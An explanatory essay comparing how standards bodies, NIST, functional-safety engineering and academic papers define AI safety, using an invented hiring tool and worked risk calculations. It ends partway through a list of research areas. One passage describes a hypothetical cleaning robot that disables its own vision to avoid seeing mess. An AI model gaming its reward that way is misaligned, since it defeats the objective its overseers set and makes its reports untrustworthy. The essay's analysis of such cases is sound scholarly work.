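# How standards bodies, ethics guidelines and researchers define AI safety, from functional errors to social harm

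## What a definition of safety has to specify

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK's House of Commons Library (Rough, 2026), describes it broadly as ways of mitigating the potential risks of AI, and adds that people still disagree about what those risks are. Engineers have long worked with a concept of safety, but AI safety has no generally shared definition, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety*. Standards bodies, ethics panels and academics have each written their own, so whether a system counts as safe can depend on which definition is used.

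Suppose a company wants software that ranks job applicants by how closely their CVs resemble those of the people it promoted over the past ten years. The software never crashes and scores every applicant as specified. But most of the people the company promoted were men, so women rank lower than equally qualified men and fewer of them get interviews.

*Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51, is published by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. It counts only injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment as harm. The tool is safe by this definition because it has injured nobody and damaged nothing. On the same facts, it is unsafe by a definition that counts discrimination as harm.

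Not all real tools are biased in this direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan had thirteen language models screen matched male and female applicants. The one model from 2023 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women and the other two showed no gap. Amazon once built a recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as Dastin reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). That program also recommended unqualified people, so it hardly worked as specified. The invented tool is a clearer example because it has no such malfunction.

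### Harm, hazard, risk and error

A harm is a bad effect on anyone or anything covered by a definition of safety. A hazard is a possible source of harm. For example, a robot arm that swings through a space where people walk is a hazard even if it hits nobody.

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, multiplies the two, so a one-in-ten chance of a harm of severity 10 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of severity 1,000 both give a risk of 1. Many people would accept frequent bruises but refuse a rare death, whatever the products are. ISO/IEC Guide 51 specifies only a "combination", which allows rare disasters to be weighted more heavily. Both definitions tie each risk to one specific harm, as *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) points out. This works better for a crushed hand than for a slow loss of trust in elections, which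 is hard to identify with a single event.

Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context. A system is safe in this sense if its risk stays below that level, even if some risk remains.

A functional error is a departure of a system from what its makers specified or intended. In the IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia's *error* (2024) covers any discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one, so whether the hiring tool is in error depends on which of those values is used for comparison. Its scores match the specified values, but many of them are probably wrong when measured against the applicants' true ability. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) includes faults that begin with a deficient specification, so a critic could call the tool faulty in engineering terms if equal treatment was one of the requirements. In this example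 it was not. The company asked only for resemblance to past promotions, which the tool's scores reflect, so the tool commits no functional error. If the company had also asked for equal treatment of men and women, the same scores would be a functional error.

### Five things to settle

A definition of safety has to specify what it applies to, which harms count, which causes count, what threshold a system must meet, and who judges whether it does. If the definition leaves one of these open, whoever applies it will decide that point themselves, perhaps without noticing. Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, divides his own one-line definition in much the same way, into context, causation, harm, risk and acceptability.

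The object can be a model (the trained program that produces the scores), a product (the model with its screens and settings), or the whole system in use, including the people who work with it. Suppose the hiring model scores women only slightly below men, but the product shows recruiters twenty names to a page, and the busy recruiters rarely open page two. The small gap in scores becomes a large gap in interviews, which a test of the model alone would miss. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that benchmarks for "safety" or "fairness" test a component, and that accidents can happen even when every component has met its specification. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) They would also include procurement, incentives and management in the object. Their account of how accidents happen is persuasive, but an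 object that wide is hard for any single supplier to certify.

Definitions of safety probably differ most in which harms they include. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words as Guide 51, but *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that the Act's concern is with health, safety and fundamental rights. Agreeing on a formula for risk therefore resolves little until someone specifies what counts as harm.

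A harm that isn't on the list can still count indirectly if it leads to one that is. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) includes biased output from a language model among its hazards, but rates the danger by the physical or mental injuries that may follow. Guide 51 could cover the hiring tool in the same way, since ISO/IEC allow for long-term consequences to health, and losing out on work can make people ill. The guide would then count the illness as harm, but not the unfairness.

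A definition of safety can cover only harm caused by malfunction, or also harm caused by misuse or by a system operating correctly. In the car industry, "functional safety" concerns hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, is a separate standard for hazards that arise even when the electronics have no such faults, for instance because a system cannot correctly perceive the car's surroundings. ISO considers this especially relevant to machine learning. Guide 51 includes misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Habli treats malicious harm as a security issue, whereas the UK government's understanding of AI safety, according to Rough, includes both deliberate and accidental harm.

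Definitions of safety usually express the threshold as an adjective. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), a study of the rules for automated driving, lists "unacceptable", "not tolerable" and "unreasonable", and points out that the formula can even be read to mean that no risk is tolerable. Engineers have long set tolerable levels of injury risk above zero, but it is much less clear what a tolerable level of discrimination would mean. Gao and colleagues hold that a screener which systematically favours either sex fails the basic requirement of equal treatment, which puts the threshold at about zero. The smallest statistically significant gender gap in their study was 0.18 percentage points. An engineer used to working with tolerable risk would want to ask whether a gap of that size matters, but a lawyer might consider the question improper.

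Finally, a definition has to specify who judges whether a risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society", but under Guide 51 either the committee that drafts a standard or the standard's user, typically the manufacturer, carries out the risk assessment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) observe in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists and that the criteria change with the industry and the application. Writing alone, Habli goes further and wants the people a system affects, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to take part in the decision. The choice of judge could determine whether the hiring tool counts as safe, since the company is content with its ranking and the women on page two don't know they were ranked.

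### Cause and kind of harm

Any harmful event has both a cause and a kind of harm, so definitions of safety should be compared on each separately. Error is a cause, while social harm is a kind of harm, meaning damage to groups, institutions, politics or culture. Describing the whole disagreement as error prevention against social harm therefore confuses the two questions. All four examples below are invented.

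| | Physical harm | Social harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional error** | A warehouse robot's software freezes. The robot fails to stop and breaks a worker's leg. | After a botched update, a benefits program misreads every application in one minority language and rejects it. A community goes without payments for months. |
| **Correct operation** | A delivery vehicle brakes hard for any object in its path, as specified. It brakes for a plastic bag, and the cyclist behind crashes into it. | The hiring tool ranks applicants as specified, and fewer women get interviews. |

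Error prevention covers the top row, and the prevention of social harm covers the right-hand column. The benefits program belongs to both. The delivery vehicle belongs to neither, but it is close to the kind of case for which ISO wrote its standard on fault-free vehicles. Car engineers had thus already extended safety beyond malfunctions without including social harm. Someone who claims that AI safety has expanded "from errors to social harm" may mean that it now covers harm that occurs without an error (a move down the grid), social harm (a move to the right), or both. Each move needs its own evidence.

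*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates the causes of AI risks from their effects. It gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them under two taxonomies. The first records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The second sorts risks by their effects into seven domains, including discrimination, misinformation and weapons. The repository supports using two axes but not these particular rows, because neither taxonomy records whether the system did what its makers specified.

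The line between the rows is not sharp. About a fifth of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded went into a category for causes that were ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI, and Kroll and colleagues doubt that accidents generally trace back to a single root cause. Misuse mostly belongs in the lower row, since a system that helps a fraudster write convincing letters is usually working correctly. The columns are also a simplification. Psychological harm, from passing distress to illness, has no column of its own, and authors differ on whether to include it even when they agree about physical harm.

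### Who writes the definitions, and whom they bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is made up of standards bodies from around the world. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a similar membership and covers electrical and electronic technology, where it works closely with ISO. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also publishes technical standards. Its best-known text on AI ethics, *Ethically Aligned Design*, came out of a separate initiative, in drafts in 2016 and 2017 and a first edition in 2019. The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence ("the expert group"), which published its ethics guidelines in April 2019. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics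 of Artificial Intelligence in 2021.

These bodies write different sorts of document. Committees of delegates from national bodies draft an international standard and look for consensus. In standards work, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest, in the wording of WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*; it does not require unanimity. (Guide 51 is strictly a guide for people who draft standards, and a guide needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote.)

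Standards are not binding in themselves, but they acquire force indirectly. Fearnley and Habli note that compliance often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal duties, and ISO/IEC (2026), in their joint rules of procedure, cite the special status that a World Trade Organization agreement gives to international standards. This encourages short, general wording, because delegates from many countries and industries have to accept the definition and manufacturers have to be able to apply it to products as different as toasters and trains. The word "tolerable" is useful here because delegates can agree on it without agreeing on a level of risk. They would find it much harder to agree on a list of political harms.

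Appointed experts or volunteers write ethics guidelines, and they need to persuade only one another. No state votes on the text, and breaking a guideline carries no legal penalty in itself. The writers can therefore name broad values, such as dignity or well-being, before anyone knows how to measure them.

UNESCO addresses its recommendations to governments. They are not binding, but states are "politically and morally obliged" to carry them out, according to Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*. For example, in a recommendation on education, UNESCO (1974) asked its member states to take whatever legislative or other steps their constitutional practice required. A definition in such a text has to suit countries with very different legal systems, which favours broad terms. It can also cover matters like culture and schooling, which are handled by governments rather than product engineers.

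A legal definition of safety can determine who pays a fine, so lawmakers need terms that a court can apply to evidence. If a statute banned "unsafe" hiring software, a judge would have to decide whether a missed interview is a harm and how many missed interviews are tolerable. Under a statute against sex discrimination, the judge would not have to answer either question. Because lawmakers can address unfairness through other laws, they have a reason to define "safety" narrowly. People writing a freestanding guideline lack that reason because they have no other statute to rely on.

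## Tolerable risk of injury and damage in the ISO and IEC standards

Engineers who write standards for ladders, ovens or industrial robots take their idea of safety from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The guide's definition of harm covers damage to people's health, to property and to the environment, although a committee may write a standard that protects only people. Neither definition mentions errors or faults, so a machine can be unsafe even when it works perfectly.

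ISO and IEC definitions of safety have always allowed some risk. The first edition of their guide, from 1990, defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". They now say it is a misunderstanding to think "safe" means protected from every hazard, and they advise drafters to avoid the word where it adds nothing. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example, because people may take "safety" as a promise that no risk remains. The same reasoning makes "safe AI" a poor name for any AI system.

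ISO and IEC give no figure for tolerable risk. The factors they list for setting it include the values of society, cost, and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. They also call for the level to be reviewed when new technology makes a lower risk affordable, so a product that was considered safe may later be considered unsafe even though it has not changed.

To reduce risk to a tolerable level, a designer first works out who will use the product, including children and others who may not understand the danger, and how they will use and misuse it. The designer then identifies each hazard and estimates the risk. If a risk is too high, the first remedy is to change the design, the next is to add a guard, and the last is to warn the user. ISO/IEC put design first because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. The designer repeats the estimate until every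 risk is tolerable.

It is unclear how much psychological harm the ISO/IEC definition of harm covers. The 1999 edition referred to "physical injury", and the 2014 edition dropped the word "physical", although ISO/IEC do not list this among the main changes. Under either wording, damage to health could include a depressive illness but probably not passing distress. If elections or a culture are damaged, only any resulting illness or physical damage counts as harm.

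### The vocabulary for trustworthy systems

ISO and IEC have another definition for information technology, including AI. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), also known as TS 5723, is a short vocabulary that defines safety as a property of a system. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". This list is nearly the same as the one in Guide 51. The wording comes from a 2017 standard on software life cycles, which referred to an "expectation" that a system would behave this way. TS 5723 changed the expectation to a property.

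Guide 51 and TS 5723 differ more in their thresholds than in their lists of what can be harmed. Guide 51 compares a risk with a tolerable level, but TS 5723 has no such level, and any state that endangers somebody seems to violate its definition of safety. No car would meet that definition if it were read literally. The phrase "defined conditions" therefore has to limit the definition, as "tolerable" does in Guide 51, but TS 5723 doesn't specify who defines the conditions. A supplier could choose dry roads and trained drivers, and so exclude the foreseeable misuse that Guide 51 requires drafters to consider.

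TS 5723 has separate entries for reliability, robustness, security, privacy and transparency, but none for fairness. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Its list of characteristics only gives examples, so a customer who expects equal treatment could add fairness. Yoo, Noh and Cho's *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, a South Korean comparison of the standards as of October 2024, quotes an ISO/IEC report on bias that leaves fairness undefined. The report's drafters connect fairness with a system's effects on individuals, groups, organisations and societies, but consider it too dependent on culture, generation and political opinion to define.

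That reason is less decisive than it seems, because tolerable risk also depends on a society's values, and ISO/IEC still use it to define safety. Perhaps the difference is that delegates who disagree about how many broken legs are tolerable still agree that a broken leg is a harm, but in questions of fairness they may disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the TS 5723 definition in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), repeats the definition almost word for word under the heading "Safe", with "should" added in front. Fairness, which includes managing harmful bias, is a separate characteristic of trustworthy AI in the framework, as are privacy, security and several others.

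NIST's concept of harm is much wider than its concept of safety. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the full text of the framework, communities, organisations, society and the planet can all suffer harm, and negative impacts include threats to civil liberties. The hiring tool from the previous section therefore does harm under the framework without being unsafe. The label may affect how much attention the tool gets, because NIST reserves the most urgent priority among safety risks for those that could cause serious injury or death. Like ISO/IEC, NIST prescribes no level of tolerable risk. It refers organisations to existing law and sector rules, and asks them to set a reasonable level themselves where none exist. (On instructions from the White House, NIST is revising the framework.)

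### Functional safety, step by step

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective or control function working correctly. In its Electropedia entry for *safety*, the IEC warns that the word's meaning can change completely in compound terms such as "functional safety". The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which dates from the late 1990s. Ladkin (2008) reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a company has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

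A chemical plant might use ordinary controls to regulate the pressure in a tank. If the pressure rises too far, the tank bursts and kills an operator. A separate protective function, consisting of a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve, shuts off the inflow before that happens. The engineers want to know how dependable this function has to be.

Engineers first estimate how often the hazard occurs. Suppose they estimate that the ordinary controls let the pressure rise dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. They could not assume a much lower rate, because IEC 61508 does not let them claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about one every eleven years, for a control system built to ordinary standards.

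Next they need a tolerable frequency, which the standard does not supply. Suppose they settle on 0.00005 a year, or one burst tank in 20,000 years. The Health and Safety Executive has suggested that a worker should face at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of death a year from all work hazards combined. An operator exposed to twenty hazards like this one would reach that limit.

The required risk reduction follows by division. The tank bursts only if the pressure rises and the protective function also fails, so:

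frequency of bursting = frequency of dangerous pressure × probability that the function fails on demand

With 0.00005 on the left and 0.1 as the first factor on the right, the probability of failure on demand can be at most 0.0005, so the function has to make the accident at least 2,000 times rarer.

IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels. PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, lists the range for each level from IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industry. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ* gives the corresponding risk reduction.

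| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | The accident becomes rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

The target of 0.0005 falls in level 3. (Green Hills Software labels the probabilities "per hour", but these are probabilities per demand. For functions in frequent or continuous use the standard has a separate scale, on which level 3 means between 0.00000001 and 0.0000001 dangerous failures an hour.)

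The required level depends heavily on the estimate of how often the pressure rises. If the controls let it rise once a year instead of once in ten years, the permitted probability drops to 0.00005, which requires level 4. According to Green Hills Software, a single programmable system can achieve level 3 at most, so the engineers would probably have to redesign the plant. If the pressure rises only once in a hundred years, level 2 is enough.

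The engineers still have to show that the equipment meets the target. For hardware, they can calculate this from failure rates and test intervals. For example, a valve might stick unnoticed once in 1,000 years on average and be tested every year. When it sticks, it stays stuck for half a year on average before a test reveals it. Its probability of failing on demand is therefore about 0.0005, which would use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for the sensor or the computer. Testing every two years instead would double that probability, and the valve alone would drop to level 2.

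Software fails because of mistakes in specification or design rather than wear, so the standard relies mostly on stricter methods of development and checking at higher levels. A level 3 rating for a program is largely a judgement about how carefully people built it, even though the level looks like a measured probability. Engineers do not have to calculate the required level. The fifth part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), illustrates qualitative as well as quantitative methods, and the choice between them depends on the industry and the circumstances.

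AI developers seldom measure safety in this way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety tests for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% relied on simple proportions, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of severity. A refusal rate measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, but not how often it receives them.

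Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse prompts on a topic by the share of real queries that concern that topic. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm, and about 5 in 10,000 real queries concern self-harm, so roughly one query in 100,000 would get an answer it should not. This calculation has the same form as the one for the tank, but it leaves out the probability that someone comes to harm after reading the answer, for which nobody has a figure.

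### Harm without a fault

In engineering, safety includes preventing injuries from machines that work correctly, as well as the failures that functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 address. A circular saw can cut off a finger while working as designed, so engineers fit a guard. They were fitting guards long before software existed, and Britain's Factory Act of 1844 required textile mills to fence dangerous machinery.

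ISO 21448, a later standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise without a fault. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from a system whose specification or performance is not good enough for the situation. The previous section's invented delivery vehicle, which brakes hard for any object in its path, has a poor specification. If it were designed to ignore plastic bags but its camera could not distinguish a bag from a rock, the problem would be its performance. In both cases the bag is what the standard calls a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the shortcoming into dangerous behaviour.

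To apply the standard, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They make the known hazardous scenarios less dangerous by improving the vehicle or restricting where it drives. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation and long test drives, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Component failure rates are of little help in this work because these hazards arise without any component failing.

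ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines harm even more narrowly than Guide 51. It counts only physical injury and damage to people's health. A crash that wrecks a parked car without hurting anyone is harm under Guide 51 but not under ISO 26262.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can be reliable or safe without being both. A reliable component does what its specification requires, whereas a safe system avoids accidents. In one of her examples, programmers at a chemical plant were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into a reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It did as specified, so the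 flow stayed low, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever it breaks down may be very unreliable, but the trains stop when it fails. TS 5723 makes the same distinction, defining reliability as performing "as required, without failure" and safety in a separate entry.

IEC 61508 covers mistakes in specifications, and these are common. In *Out of control* (2003), the Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems and attributed 44% of them primarily to inadequate specification. A defender of the error-prevention view could therefore argue, with some justification, that the instruction to the programmers was itself an error. But this holds only if "error" includes any decision that turns out to cause harm. All harm from machines would then come from error by definition,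 and "error prevention" would no longer be a narrower aim than safety.

Under Guide 51, engineers judge a product by the injury and damage it may do, whatever the cause, and functional safety is one part of that work. Engineering safety has therefore always covered physical harm from systems that work correctly, contrary to the claim that AI ethics extended it to them from malfunctions. Engineers did, however, consider only a narrow list of harms.

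### What the AI standards add

Machine learning makes the usual proof of functional safety harder. A working group of the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology explains in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system operates deterministically and safely across all its functions. A learned component inherits the imperfections of its training data, and people may be unable to explain its decisions. The methods used to build it also differ greatly from those that conventional standards recommend. The group concludes that engineers will need other kinds of safety argument, and it found no generally agreed norms of good practice for AI.

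ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, describes three ways to use AI in relation to functional safety. An AI system can be part of the protective function, it can control equipment that a conventional protective function keeps safe, or engineers can use it as a tool to design protective functions. The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for the first, the second needs additional measures, and no known set of measures is enough for the third.

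An AI system is easiest to fit into IEC 61508 when it has a conventional guard around it. Suppose the chemical plant replaces its ordinary controls with a neural network but keeps the sensor, the small computer and the valve. The plant then has to establish how often the network lets the pressure rise, but not that the network is safe in itself. That rate is still hard to estimate, because the network may meet conditions missing from its training data, and if the true rate is ten times the estimate, the requirement on the guard moves up a level. The guard also needs a simple dangerous state that a sensor can detect, such as high pressure, so it would not help with the hiring tool, where each individual ranking looks harmless.

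TR 5469 contains information rather than requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025 and has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles. It combines the concerns of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by covering both errors in AI components and outputs that are inadequate even though nothing is broken. These documents extend the range of causes that engineers have to consider, but they keep to the traditional harms. ISO/IEC's general report on trustworthy AI, TR 24028, also keeps to these harms, since according to Yoo and colleagues it defines harm in the terms of Guide 51.

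The standards for managing organisations address effects on society. ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 guidance on AI risk management, builds on a general management standard that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own, so missing a sales target counts as a risk even though it injures nobody. A company that has fairness among its objectives can likewise treat discrimination as a risk. The guidance lists fairness and safety as separate objectives, and safety again means not endangering life, health, property or the environment.

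ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, goes further by setting requirements. To be certified under it, an organisation must assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting such an assessment. If the company with the hiring tool followed that guidance properly, its assessment would record that women were losing interviews. But certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI. It does not show that a particular product is below a tolerable level of discrimination, and the standard sets no such level.

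ISO and IEC address social harm, but they call it "impact" rather than a lack of safety. The wording matters because a manufacturer must reduce an intolerable risk of injury until it is tolerable, whereas an impact assessment can end with a documented decision to carry on. European committees are writing separate standards for the EU's AI Act, which has to protect fundamental rights as well as safety.

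At least one standards organisation already uses "safety" more broadly. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) describes UL 3115, a 2026 document from the American product-safety organisation UL. It applies to purely digital products, such as a customer service chatbot, as well as to cars and medical devices, and its topics include identifying bias. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues see this as a shift in the industry. UL 3115 is rather weak evidence of such a shift, because UL can issue an "outline of investigation" of this kind without the consensus that an ISO or IEC committee needs. A change to the general definition of harm would have to come through Guide 51, which ISO/IEC placed under periodic review in October 2024.

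## Accidents, uncertainty and catastrophe in academic definitions

Academics can define AI safety without a committee's approval, and they disagree more than the standards bodies do. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), researchers' suggestions at a US National Science Foundation workshop ranged from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen".

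Many of the differences between definitions concern intention. A system can follow its specification and still fail to do what its designers wanted if they wrote the specification badly. It can also do what they wanted and harm other people. Guide 51 covers injuries in both cases, but some academic definitions leave out harm that the designers intended or knowingly accepted.

### Accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design real-world AI systems badly. It notes that public discussions often called preventing such accidents "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broader conception but credit the 2016 paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

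Amodei and colleagues illustrate accidents with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that is faster. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. They also want it to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and since they cannot ask the staff about every object, it has to guess from a few answers. While it is still learning, it may try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. If it is trained in an office and then used on a factory floor, it may use methods that are dangerous there.

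In the vase and disabled-vision examples, the designers have chosen the wrong objective, so even a robot that learned to pursue it perfectly would do harm. In the phone example, they know what they want, but it is impractical to check for it often. In the mop and factory examples, the objective may be right, but the robot has learned too little to pursue it safely.

The robot that knocks over the vase does what its designers specified, but Amodei and colleagues still count this as an accident because they compare a system's behaviour with what the designer had in mind, even informally. Their definition therefore covers more than malfunction in the narrow sense, and later authors have kept this breadth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" for any unintended harm, including harm from a system that does its assigned task effectively.

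Under this definition, the safety of the hiring tool depends on what the company knows. The company wanted good employees and did not expect women to lose interviews, so the result is an accident. If an employee then points out the gap and the managers decide to keep the tool, the harm is no longer an accident because they now expect it, even though women lose just as many interviews as before.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), first presented at a 2020 workshop, Raji and Dobbe object to this reliance on the designer's intent. They point out that people who control a system sometimes knowingly put their own interests above other people's. One of their examples is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations, which exposed customers' private records and led to a class action.

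They also re-examine a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so their categories have no obvious place for managers' failure to monitor operators.

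The objection about intent seems right, although Amodei and colleagues did consider other people's interests. They describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and note that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. But they assume the designer shares this concern.

Amodei and colleagues supported work on the related problems of fairness, privacy, security and abuse, but did not treat them as accidents. Accidents were once the main subject of AI safety, but the field now uses the term more widely. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts Amodei and colleagues' scope with a later one that includes monitoring and systemic effects. *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lists accidents alongside misuse and loss of human control.

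### Risk and uncertainty

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, IBM researcher Varshney (2016) started from engineering rather than the designer's intentions. Varshney defined safety as the reduction or minimisation of the risk and epistemic uncertainty of harmful events, adapting a definition from the risk theorists Möller and Hansson. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a poor choice of headline on a news site is not a safety issue.

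Risk here means expected cost. Machine-learning researchers already try to minimise something of this form, the expected loss of a model h:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∬ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

X is what the model receives, such as a scan, and Y is the truth, such as whether the patient has a tumour. The loss L measures how far the model's answer is from the truth, and f describes how likely each combination of scan and truth is. Since nobody knows f, developers average the loss over m examples instead:

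average loss = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

A low average error is weak evidence of safety if the test examples differ from the cases the model will be used on, or include very few cases of some kind. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that look for tumours in scans, and nine in ten of its patients are under 75. Program A's makers tested it on patients of all ages, while program B's makers tested it only on patients under 75.

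| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in testing | 4% | 4% |
| Error rate, patients under 75 | 4% | 4% |
| Error rate, patients 75 and over | 4% | unknown |
| Errors among 1,000 patients 75 and over | about 40 | between 0 and 1,000 |
| Error rate across all the hospital's patients | 4% | between 3.6% and 13.6% |

The two programs have the same average loss. Under Varshney's definition, B is less safe because nobody knows how it performs on older patients. That holds even if B later turns out to be the better program. If B had scored 3% in testing, a hospital comparing only the averages would have bought it.

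Even if B made no mistakes in an extra test on twenty older patients, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. B could also decline to answer and pass the scan to a doctor. Programs usually do this when a case is close to the boundary between two answers, but Varshney warns that distance from the boundary means little where there is no data. He recommends always sending rare cases to a person.

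Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, describe a project to predict which IBM employees would resign. The data included no one like an employee in Australia who had gone seventeen years without a promotion, so people checked cases like that by hand.

Average loss can also hide how severe the mistakes are. If L counts every mistake as 1, forty missed tumours and forty false alarms get the same score. Varshney would prefer a loss that reflects harm to people, but then someone has to decide whose harm to include.

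Varshney and Alemzadeh illustrate that choice with a model for approving loans for solar panels in rural India. Including applicants' surnames made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate, which suited the lender. But surnames there strongly indicate religion and caste, so including them also made the model less fair. Varshney and Alemzadeh regard this loss of fairness as the true harm from society's perspective, so a model can do what the lender wants and still be unsafe.

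They propose that the risk of harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. A lender that wrongly refuses 8% of creditworthy men could then wrongly refuse up to 10% of creditworthy women. The ISO and IEC standards don't put a number on tolerable discrimination. The 5/4 limit is crude, though, because the lender could also meet it by wrongly refusing more men.

Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude harm that is delayed and only hypothetical. They do not consider it a safety issue when an algorithm shows someone an advertisement for a lower-paid job, even though that person might be worse off years later as a result. A hiring tool probably does raise a safety issue under their definition, because it supports an immediate decision about a particular applicant. Yet the advertisements and the tool could have much the same effect on women's pay.

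In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond take nearly the opposite view of small harms. They report on a January 2023 workshop where participants discussed social media users who feel worse about their bodies after scrolling through a feed. Each user suffers little, but the participants considered the harm catastrophic if the feed reaches millions of people a day. Varshney allows for the cost of a set of events as well as of a single event, so he could add up the small harms and compare the total with his threshold. In his examples, though, he judges low-stakes outcomes one at a time.

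### Catastrophe

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) focuses mainly on much larger harms. It defines machine-learning safety as a field of research rather than a property of systems. The field, by this definition, aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

Long-tail risks come from rare events, some of which have extreme effects. A self-driving car that handles ordinary stop signs may fail when it encounters one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped a trillion dollars off share values in minutes.

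Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field into four areas:

- Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks.
- Monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour.
- Alignment means building models that pursue human values, even those that are hard to specify.
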